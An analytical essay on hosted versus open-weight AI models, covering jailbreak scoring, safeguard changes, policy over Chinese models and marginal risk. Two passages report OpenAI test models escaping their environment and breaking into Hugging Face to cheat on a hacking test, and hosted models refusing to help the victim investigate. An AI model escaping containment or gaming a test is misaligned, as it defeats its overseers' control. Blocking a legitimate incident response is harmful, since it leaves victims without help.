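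Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four things and adds up the scores. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. Breadth is the range of attacks or targets the same technique works for. Ease of weaponization depends on how much effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. The total sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise, for example if nobody can fix the problem soon, but can't lower.

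Capability gain matters most, because a score of zero there ends the calculation at CJS-0. In effect, the scale measures marginal risk. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else would have been serious, but one that produced the same finding today would score zero because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

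If Anthropic's tests of weaker models were right, Amazon's bypass would presumably rate CJS-0, even though the technique was simple and easy to discover. The decisive criterion is, conveniently for Anthropic, the one its own defence relied on. This is somewhat less concerning because Amazon, which had raised the alarm, helped draft the scale.

A bigger problem is that the baseline rises whenever any developer releases a stronger model. Once several public models can do something dangerous, a jailbreak that unlocks the same ability in another model scores zero, although attackers as a group may be doing more damage than before. Officials can therefore use the scale to judge whether recalling a single model would help, but not whether the industry as a whole has released too much.

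### Looser safeguards from August to November

Anthropic began narrowing the classifiers about five weeks after Fable's return. On 7 August it cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It had launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked. With expert advice, it rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail and retrained the classifier on new examples. Fable could then explain a blood test or help a student, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model.

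Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says users of its programming agent, Claude Code, could expect about 60 per cent fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of that reduction came from a new policy of letting the public use Fable to find software flaws, rather than from a more accurate classifier. Requests to write exploits or to test a network by attacking it still went to Opus. The 60 per cent figure was relative to the previous safeguards on Fable 5, so some of the reduction may also have come from undoing July's tightening.

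The new policy is hard to reconcile with the June order. The government had forced Fable offline after researchers used a trick to make it find flaws. Less than three months later, any customer could ask it to find them, and the government did not reimpose the controls. Officials may have learned more from their own tests, or competing models may have made the ability seem ordinary. Either way, the events of the summer support Anthropic's view that this bypass had not been an emergency.

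Customers wanted looser controls, unlike those in Zittrain's account. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic also relaxed its rule, introduced with Fable 5, of keeping business customers' data for 30 days to help detect attacks. Eligible customers could use Fable without that storage while Anthropic prepared a system that would keep the data under the customers' control.

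In November Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which blocked 55 per cent fewer requests in early tests. That figure can't simply be combined with September's 60 per cent, which counted interruptions per session in one product. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that the company said the safeguards were as strong as before. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, many requests about cybersecurity and biology still go to weaker models, though biologists, like security teams, can now apply for fewer restrictions.

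## Downloadable models after Kimi K3

The order that took Fable 5 offline would have done little against an open-weight model, because users would already have copies. That makes open-weight models the main test of whether openness survives in AI. Zittrain's argument depends on whether they stay good enough to compete with hosted models. In July 2026 it also came to depend on whether the US government would let American companies use the best ones, which were Chinese.

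### Published weights can't be recalled

A model's weights are a very large file. Anyone who downloads the file can copy it, retrain the model or share it, and their copy keeps working even if the developer deletes the original. In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party say that companies can rename a downloaded model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

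The developer also loses most of its safeguards. Monitoring, safety classifiers and bans on abusive users all require control over access, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The main remaining safeguard is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo it. The House committees put the cost of removing one leading Chinese model's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but AISI's testers got it to comply without removing its safeguards, by repeating the request.

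Honest users value the same permanence. Fable 5's customers lost access to their model in an afternoon, which can't happen to a business that builds on an open model.

### The hardware for the largest models

An open model can be too large to run at home. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). Even at four bits per parameter, a common way to shrink a model, the weights fill 1,400 gigabytes. A top gaming graphics card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model would take 44 of them. K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, which reduces computing but doesn't save much memory, since the next token may need different ones. Webster writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the most capable models can need millions of dollars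 of hardware to run at full capacity.

Smaller models do run on home computers. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which came out in August under a permissive licence, has 27 billion parameters and would take up about 14 gigabytes at four bits per parameter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best models within a year. So a hobbyist can have a model that nobody else controls, but it will be up to a year behind the best models.

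Most people who want to use a model as large as K3 have to rent it from a hosting company, which can monitor requests and close accounts much as OpenAI can. But many companies can host the same weights, so a customer who loses one host can try another. Developers have begun to set conditions for hosting. Webster reports that Moonshot asks outside hosts for a share of their revenue, and that Alibaba has followed.

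### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Zhipu, the Beijing company also known as Z.AI, released the weights of GLM-5.2 within days of the Fable 5 shutdown. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares the two models on Artificial Analysis's general index. GLM-5.2 scored 51, level with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Fable 5, which was unavailable when GLM-5.2 came out, scored 60.

Demand for open models grew quickly that summer. In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) reported in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that one hosting company, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. An AFP story in Digital Journal, *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* (2026), linked the growth to the American restrictions. The restrictions probably helped, but open models were also improving and were much cheaper.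 In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

An incident in July gave companies another reason to keep an open model available. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of some of its models when they escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, to cheat on the test. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with Claude Opus and Fable, but the models' safeguards blocked much of the work because it involved real attack code. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes how the company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware. The model helped it work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without sending sensitive data outside the company.

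Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. Uren notes that K3 placed third among all models in one independent ranking, second in another, and first in one for building websites. Moonshot said K3 still trailed the most powerful closed models.

### The plan to restrict Chinese models

American officials had considered restricting Chinese models before. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. The White House also considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who didn't want regulation to hold back innovation stopped both plans. By July 2026 some of them had left, and K3 revived the idea of restricting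 Chinese models.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions within a week of K3's announcement, citing the allegation that Moonshot had distilled Claude. According to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, officials also discussed barring American cloud companies from doing business with developers of Chinese open models. Moonshot had not yet published K3's weights, so nobody could have misused them. Officials were reacting to alleged copying, competition and what hackers might do later.

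Much of the technology industry objected. David Sacks, the White House adviser, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which more than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August. The signatories argued that open weights strengthen competition and keep customers from becoming locked into a single provider, but conceded that a developer loses control of weights once it has released them. Google and OpenAI signed a few days late, after people noticed their absence, and Anthropic didn't sign. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) thought that what had happened to Fable 5 gave the signatories good reason to fear restrictions in the name of safety.

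The signatories had money at stake too. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services. On the other side, the Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Fortune (2026) on 23 July that he did not support a ban, and Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated one. These accounts can all be true, because a company can oppose a ban and still lobby for narrower measures that hurt the same competitors. Christopher Padilla, the former export official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money.

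The administration backed off and turned to making American models more competitive. In early August it completed the framework for voluntary reviews that the June executive order had promised. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the White House didn't plan to publish the framework, which explicitly states that it should not be read as restricting open models after their release. So the government asked to see the strongest closed models in advance and left open models alone, even though only closed models can be withdrawn after release.

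Once again customers did not behave as Zittrain had predicted. Many businesses, along with the companies that serve them, fought to keep open models.

### Mandatory tests

On Anthropic's website, Amodei set out the main alternative to a ban. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory pre-release safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He rejected the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a biological weapon, while a defence would take years.

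Mike Masnick, who founded the technology site Techdirt, was unconvinced. In the full title of his reply, shortened here to *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026), he accused the company of wanting to ban everything that makes those models good. He defended distillation as a form of learning from observed results, and considered complaints about it hypocritical from companies that had trained on other people's books.

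Whether mandatory tests would amount to a ban on open models depends on what a model has to do to pass. Fable 5 can write exploits, but it could pass a test of the whole service because its classifiers block most requests for them. An open model with the same ability can't rely on classifiers, since users can remove them. The most capable open models would therefore fail that test, even though no rule mentioned openness. Testing ability alone would treat open and closed models equally, but it would also keep Fable 5 off the market. Amodei said tests should settle whether open models are riskier, and he didn't rule out that better safeguards would let them pass. He didn't say what should happen to a model that failed.

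Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* offers a partial answer by proposing that models must pass the tests before anyone can sell or offer them in the United States. China already requires developers to get approval before offering a model to its public, though it mostly checks political content. But the US rule wouldn't stop a developer in Beijing from publishing a model that had failed, or anyone from downloading it. Amodei accepted that tests would have to be global to work and that China would have to take part.

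Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) makes a broader case for openness. Open models can run on a drone or a car without a connection to a data centre, outsiders can build specialised products around them, and they keep a handful of companies from dominating AI. It also claims that open models are not inherently less secure, because anyone can examine them. Examination can reveal hidden flaws in a model, but it doesn't stop a user from removing the safeguards on purpose. The Hugging Face incident is a stronger argument for openness, because closed models' safeguards stopped the victim of an attack from investigating it.

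### Rules for hosts and clouds

Even if nobody can recall the weights, a government can still act on the companies that run them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. K3's size creates one, because few organisations own enough hardware to run it at full speed. The 2025 liability plan would have targeted hosts by making them responsible for breaches caused by Chinese models, and most would presumably have stopped offering those models.

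A rule for American hosts would affect start-ups and small firms most, since they can't afford to run a large model themselves. A foreign intelligence service has its own data centres, and a criminal can rent from a host abroad. A milder rule could require hosts to watch for attacks and close abusive accounts, which would restore some of the control a developer gives up when it publishes weights. Customers of those hosts would then be using something much closer to a tethered product.

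Adding a developer to the Entity List would be less effective than the threats in July implied. The list restricts what Americans may export to a company, not what they may download from it, and Just Security called it puzzling to use export controls against imports. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, and Hugging Face could still use its GLM-5.2 model eighteen months later.

### Beijing's position

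China's government could end most of these releases. On 8 July, China Economic Review's *Beijing weighing up curbing overseas access to top Chinese AI models* (2026) summarised a Reuters report that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu over the previous month and discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including some not yet released. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) adds that concern about American models like Mythos had increased interest in protecting Chinese technology. The officials apparently wanted to keep valuable technology in China as well as prevent misuse.

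Nine days later President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. Some observers concluded that the matter was settled, but Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, thought Beijing had not decided how much openness to allow, because Xi had also called for security and controllability in the same speech. Open models had brought China customers and goodwill abroad, and Chinese developers lacked the chips to serve all those users themselves.

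Webster doubted that fear of dissidents would lead to a ban, since China already monitors its internet closely. A cyberattack or a biological weapon traced to a Chinese model seemed more likely to cause one. Officials may also believe they have time, because American developers will probably encounter any new danger first. Uren was more pessimistic, and suspected in July that the "golden age" of powerful open models was ending.

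The release of downloadable models had not ended by December. Moonshot published the weights of a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November, so whatever limits Beijing had discussed had not stopped China's leading developer from releasing weights.

### American pressure in the autumn

The US government also stopped short of a ban, but the pressure grew. In September a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found in mid-October that the government had put no developer on the Entity List over distillation and was relying on narrower measures, such as limits on what public bodies may buy.

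The House committees published their report on 20 November after a seven-month investigation. Smalley (2026) writes in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the report singled out Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, for using Chinese models in tasks such as customer assistance and coding. The committees found that companies chose these models because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and that no American open model could compete on price and performance. Their first recommendation is to build an American open model that can.

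The report also describes actual misuse, in which an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The attack is closer than anything known about Fable 5 to the shocking event that Zittrain thought might lead to a lockdown. Two months later, neither Washington nor Beijing had banned open weights in response.

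The United States may reduce the supply of open models without banning downloads. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that new limits on the use of overseas data centres, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's defences against distillation, were delaying Zhipu's GLM-5.5 and other models. If developers release models less often, users can keep the ones they have, but those will fall further behind closed models.

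### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the gap in time. They take an open model's score at release and find the date when a closed model first reached that score.

| Source and date | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
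| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Amazon's Ergo | 175 days at release, 177 days by 3 December |

Epoch AI's latest estimate is that open models lag by an average of four months in general ability, or 8 points on its combined index of many tests, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap was slightly smaller in October 2025, at around three months, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and found that leading open models released since 2024 were mostly two to six months behind when they came out. His figures for 3 December are larger than his release-date figures because the gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

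All these comparisons use closed models that the public could buy, and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Public tests may also overstate how good open models are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones that developers can't prepare for, and found that the public tests understate the gap by almost half. If so, Epoch AI's four-month gap would be closer to eight months. The analysis also notes that outside hosts sometimes run open models badly, which would make the gap on private tests look larger than it is.

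The gap in hacking ability between open and closed models is roughly the time defenders have to fix what the strongest closed models can find. AISI measured it at six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven in July 2026. The House committees wrote that a six-month lead could no longer be assumed in cybersecurity. They cited an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which was then five months old. On Epoch AI's broader set of tests, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. The two estimates differ by only a month or two, and either gives a hospital very little time to replace old equipment.

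The House committees' investigation shows that open models are good enough to compete for ordinary business use. So far, they provide the open competition that Zittrain worried about losing.

### Why companies open or close their models

Meta was the leading American publisher of large open models until it changed course. In July 2024 it released the weights of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, only 71 days behind the closed models by Raschka's measure. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026, and Epoch AI's data list it as available only through a programming interface. Zuckerberg cited future danger, but Meta can also charge for a closed model. Three months after releasing Muse Spark, Meta signed the letter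 in favour of open weights.

OpenAI moved the other way in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss. Sam Altman said he wanted the world to build on an open American system based on democratic values. Two days later OpenAI released GPT-5, which it kept closed. GPT-5 scores 150 on Epoch AI's index, and the larger gpt-oss model scores about 141. OpenAI could therefore win back developers from Chinese models without giving away its main product.

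Chinese companies have been just as practical. Zhipu's director of product, Zixuan Li, said in late 2025 that it was "necessary to be open right now for people to use our models", which suggests the policy could change once customers trust them. Alibaba kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 closed in early 2026. Webster thinks the reason was most likely commercial, because Alibaba runs a large cloud business and wants customers to use its own service. Alibaba published weights for the equivalent Qwen 3.8 model after Moonshot showed a way to charge outside hosts.

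Two large Western models appeared in the autumn. The French company Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October. Brookings explains that companies like Mistral give away the model and earn money by adapting it for customers or hosting it. On 1 December Amazon released Ergo and presented it as an American alternative to Chinese models. Amazon also rents out the computers that many customers will need to run it.

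Raschka found that Ergo's general score matched that of the original Fable 5. Models with equal general scores can differ in hacking ability, so this doesn't show that Ergo is as dangerous as officials thought Fable 5 was. But Amazon's warning had led the government to force Fable 5 offline in June, and less than six months later Amazon published Ergo, which has about the same general ability and can't be recalled.

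## Whether central control reduces harm

Amazon can't recall Ergo, but a company that hosts its model can replace it overnight. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, then restored the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's downloadable models, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a better one, but the copies people had already downloaded would have kept working.

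The provider of a hosted model can also monitor its users, ban abusers and patch safeguards, but only for its own model. Someone banned from Claude can open another account, go to a less careful provider or download an open model. The harm a ban prevents therefore depends on how much worse the abuser's next-best option is, so the number of banned accounts is a poor measure of it.

### Marginal risk

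*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes six steps for assessing marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do.

1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Find out how much of this harm occurs without open models.
3. Find out what already protects people, such as spam filters or criminal law.
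4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, compared with older tools or hosted models.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt to the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six could still be right, but they were not sufficient evidence of added risk. They concluded that open image models had added considerably to sexual deepfakes, because people could train the models to depict a particular person. They also concluded that open language models had added little to the automated search for software flaws, because attackers and defenders had used other tools for that for years. This second conclusion assumed that defenders would still have better access to the best tools.

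Suppose a criminal group of modest skill wants to use Kimi K3 to break into a small company's network. Such groups already had free hacking tools and, from June 2026, the open model GLM-5.2. The company's main protections are software updates and alarms that people respond to.

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, and its British counterpart AISI tested K3 in July. On a simulated network attack with 32 steps, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. But K3 was much worse at writing exploits. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs in the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models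 did so for 20 flaws on average.

K3 therefore added some risk for weakly defended companies and probably little for well-defended ones. The simulated network had no defenders or alarms, so ordinary precautions should stop some of these attacks. The comparison with closed models is less reassuring than it looks from the scores, because the testers had switched off those models' safeguards. K3's safeguards did not hinder the tests. K3 may be more useful than a stronger model to a criminal who can't get past the stronger model's safeguards.

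The best public evidence on biology is older. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as a determined attacker could. The concern was that it could help a novice create a known biological agent. In Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the imagined attacker has expert knowledge of AI and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but can't train such a model from scratch. OpenAI's researchers trained away nearly all of the model's refusals, then trained it further on biology problems while giving it access to a web browser.

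The altered model still scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and it led on that one by a single point. It was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In outside tests it scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1, the open model used for comparison. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to biological risk but wouldn't substantially advance what open models could do.

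That was a serious attempt to test the model people could make from gpt-oss, instead of the version OpenAI published, which refuses harmful requests. Its main weakness is that written questions are a poor substitute for watching novices work in a laboratory. OpenAI also didn't give the rival open models the same extra training, so it may have overstated how much gpt-oss added.

The result can't be extended to the much stronger open models of 2026. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel complain in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without publishing comparable tests. Wallace and colleagues also warned that a series of releases could together reach a dangerous level of risk even if each added little. The draft scale for jailbreaks has the same problem. Marginal risk is a sensible way to judge a single release,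 but someone also has to track the cumulative risk.

### Buying time for defence

Restriction can still be useful if everyone will eventually have the same ability, because it gives defenders time to make repairs.

Suppose defenders fix half of the remaining known flaws every four months, and an equally capable open model arrives after eight months. A quarter of the flaws are still unfixed when it arrives. If the delay is *d* months and defenders take *h* months to fix half of what remains, the share still unfixed is (1/2)^(*d*/*h*).

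| Time to fix half | Exposed after a 4-month delay | After 8 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 25% | 6% | 2% |
| 4 months | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| 8 months | 71% | 50% | 35% |

Halving the repair time helps as much as doubling the delay. The company restricting a model doesn't control the delay, which ends when any competitor publishes an equally capable model, but it can pay for repairs.

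Attackers can still use any flaws that defenders haven't fixed when the open model arrives. If attackers and defenders got the model on the same day, and defenders fixed half the remaining flaws every four months, the average flaw would be open to attack for 5.8 months. If attackers got it eight months after defenders, the average would fall to 1.4 months, counting flaws fixed before then as zero.

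In practice, repair speeds vary. Browsers update themselves within days, while a hospital may never update an old scanner, so the last quarter probably includes many of the systems that are hardest to protect. The example also covers only flaws that defenders know about. Glasswing's partners found flaws faster than maintainers could fix them, so a restricted model can add to the list of known flaws without speeding up repairs.

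Open release ends the delay, but it may also speed up repairs. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics? (2026)* suggests using open models to draft and test patches, and to examine private code that a company can't send to an outside provider. Open models could also slow repairs if they raise more false alarms, since someone has to check each one.

Attackers may get access to a model before its public release. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that a state agency might steal a model's weights, distil the model or buy access through an intermediary, whereas a small hospital can do none of these. If serious attackers find substitutes sooner than most defenders do, restriction prolongs the attackers' advantage. Restriction mainly delays casual attackers, who have no other way to get the model's capabilities.

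Commey also calculates how likely a head start is to work. Selected defenders must have their protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If both happen at random but at constant average rates, the chance of success is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the defenders' rate of deployment per year, λ is the adversaries' rate of finding a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start in years. With Commey's illustrative starting values, defenders take about five months on average and adversaries a little over a year. A one-year head start then works about 70 per cent of the time. If defenders take two years and adversaries three months, it works 11 per cent of the time, and even an unlimited head start would do hardly any better.

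Nobody has measured these rates. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, thinks adversaries find substitutes very quickly. Its *Model Panic* cites AISLE and another security firm, which within weeks used older open models to get results comparable to Mythos Preview's on the same software. It also cites Sakana AI, a Japanese company that reported matching Mythos by coordinating several models. These examples are reasons to doubt that restricting one model keeps an ability from spreading. But the security firms knew where Mythos had found flaws, and K3 failed to write a single complete exploit in July, which suggests that the harder ability had not yet spread to open models. Zhipu's newest open model had roughly caught up by the autumn, so Anthropic's restriction probably gave defenders about half a year.

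A half-year delay helps defenders much less in biology than in software. A software company can write one patch and copy it to every machine, but a vaccine needs development, trials, factories and people willing to take it. If halving the population's vulnerability to a new pathogen took four years, 89 per cent of that vulnerability would remain after an eight-month delay. A restriction would have to last for years to give defenders enough time, and competitors may not allow that. Even if nobody used the delay to prepare, it would still postpone the danger, which matters a lot if the danger is a pandemic.

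Some defences against biological attacks don't depend on controlling any model. An attacker needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill as well as information. Özcan and colleagues recommend stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop a dangerous order whichever model the customer had used.

### Safer open weights

Users can remove most of the safeguards that publishers have so far built into model weights, which strengthens the case for central control. Within months of gpt-oss's release, people had published hundreds of versions with the refusals removed. Removable safeguards may still deter someone who won't look for an altered copy, but they do little against a determined attacker.

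O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to stop a model from learning dangerous biology. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a prepared list, which removed 8.4 per cent of the main training documents. In a milder version, a small classifier kept some harmless documents that the list would have removed from the last stage of training. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training the model.

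The filtered models did no better than chance on biology questions designed to prevent guessing, and matched the unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it through 10,000 training steps. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had failed within several hundred steps or fewer.

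This is the most encouraging result for open weights, but it has large gaps. The models were small and weak by current standards, and the questions tested harmless knowledge related to biological threats, not the ability to carry out an attack. A filtered model could also use the missing information if someone put it in the prompt. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, helped with that, but no combination of safeguards withstood both retraining and a prompt that supplied the answer.

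Ten thousand steps is also inexpensive to run. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing for someone with suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues had expected the data to be the main obstacle, because the documents and tests they used had cost another team more than $200,000. That cost may well stop a novice, but a state laboratory could afford it, and someone else might publish the data.

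Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting how mutations affect viruses, while they kept almost all their ability with other proteins. The effect was stronger in larger models. But retraining on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for about $80, even in the largest model. The sequences came from a widely used scientific database, so obtaining them would not be much of an obstacle in this case.

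OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It cut several biology datasets roughly in half, yet the model did about as well on biology as a model of similar general ability trained without the cut. Halving the training data on a subject evidently doesn't have the effect that removing it all might. Casper and colleagues think filtering works best for whole fields of technical knowledge and poorly for general habits, such as a tendency to insult people. Hacking is especially difficult to filter, because a model trained on nothing about attacks wouldn't be much use to defenders.

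Other methods have not solved the problem. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation (2026)* concludes that attempts to make a model resist harmful retraining are unreliable. A more promising idea is to confine dangerous knowledge to a small part of a model during training. The developer could then remove that part before publishing the weights and offer the complete model to vetted users. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)*, it remains uncertain how well any of these safeguards work against real attackers.

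### Single points of failure

OpenAI's bad update to GPT-4o illustrates both a danger and an advantage of central control, because the fault and its correction each reached everyone at once. A business running its own copy of an open model can test an update before adopting it, and a fault in one copy needn't affect the others. Kapoor and colleagues compare dependence on a few models to dependence on a few processor designs. The Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws, disclosed in 2018, affected a huge number of machines. Popular open models can spread a shared flaw too, so openness helps only if people use different models or alter them.

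A breach at a provider could be worse than a faulty update. A thief who copied the weights of Mythos would have its hacking abilities without Anthropic's monitoring. The provider may also hold its customers' prompts, which in a security programme could describe flaws they haven't fixed.

Refusing to release a dangerous model protects outsiders only if the developer can also contain it. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's investigation identified an internal research model as the main cause, according to Commey. OpenAI was running that model with reduced safeguards, and no customer had access to it.

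Safeguards hindered Hugging Face, the victim of the same attack, when hosted models refused to help with much of its investigation. This false positive was more serious than an interrupted coding task because the intruder was not subject to those safeguards. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advises other organisations to choose and test, before an attack, a model they can run themselves, but it does not argue against safeguards on hosted models.

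That is good advice for a company with the necessary hardware. Others could apply for vetted access, but ORF Middle East objects that nobody drawing up a list of approved organisations can know who will be attacked next. Commey suggests an emergency service that would give identified responders temporary access and record how they used it. Providers would have to make it hard for attackers to impersonate responders.

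### Which harms favour control

Central control does the most good against casual abuse that a hosted service makes easy. Most of the people who asked Grok to undress women on X would probably not have learned to install and run an image generator, so xAI could have prevented much of that harm by refusing. Commey's model supports the general point. It compares four policies, from hosted access to nearly unrestricted weights, under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Hosted access came out best in 2.5 per cent of the quarter of cases with the least casual misuse, and in 38 per cent of the quarter with the most. These percentages depend heavily on the assumptions and aren't probabilities, but it makes sense that hosted access does better when casual misuse is more common.

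Central control does much less to reduce deepfakes that people make at home with models they already have. Kapoor and colleagues thought it more feasible to act against the images and the models adapted to make them, though Civitai's ban probably hindered mainly beginners.

Whether central control reduces harm from hacking depends on which ability is restricted. Restricting a model that writes complete exploits is reasonable while no open model can do the same, provided defenders use the time to fix vulnerabilities. There is little reason to restrict help with finding flaws that open models can already find, because an attacker can easily switch models, while a small company under attack may have no alternative ready.

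The case for long-lasting control is strongest for dangerous biology, because the harm could be enormous and defenders can't quickly make people less vulnerable. A precise restriction, like the narrower biology safeguards that Anthropic gave Fable 5 in August, can also burden honest users fairly little. But restricting one company's model will not stop a capable attacker once an equally good open model exists, and filtering the open model's training data would make the attacker's work harder without preventing it.

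## Who controls the switch: companies, governments and dependent users

A provider that can cut off a criminal can cut off anyone else, and a court or government can order it to. Zittrain called the result "perfect enforcement". Under ordinary law, police overlook minor offences, and people sometimes break a rule they think is wrong and defend themselves later. Neither can happen when the product itself enforces the rule.

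### Perfect enforcement

Zittrain described three methods, and all of them work on hosted AI models.

| Method | Older example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption: design the product so that it can't do the forbidden thing | DVD players that spoil copies made on video tape | Classifiers that block requests for exploits |
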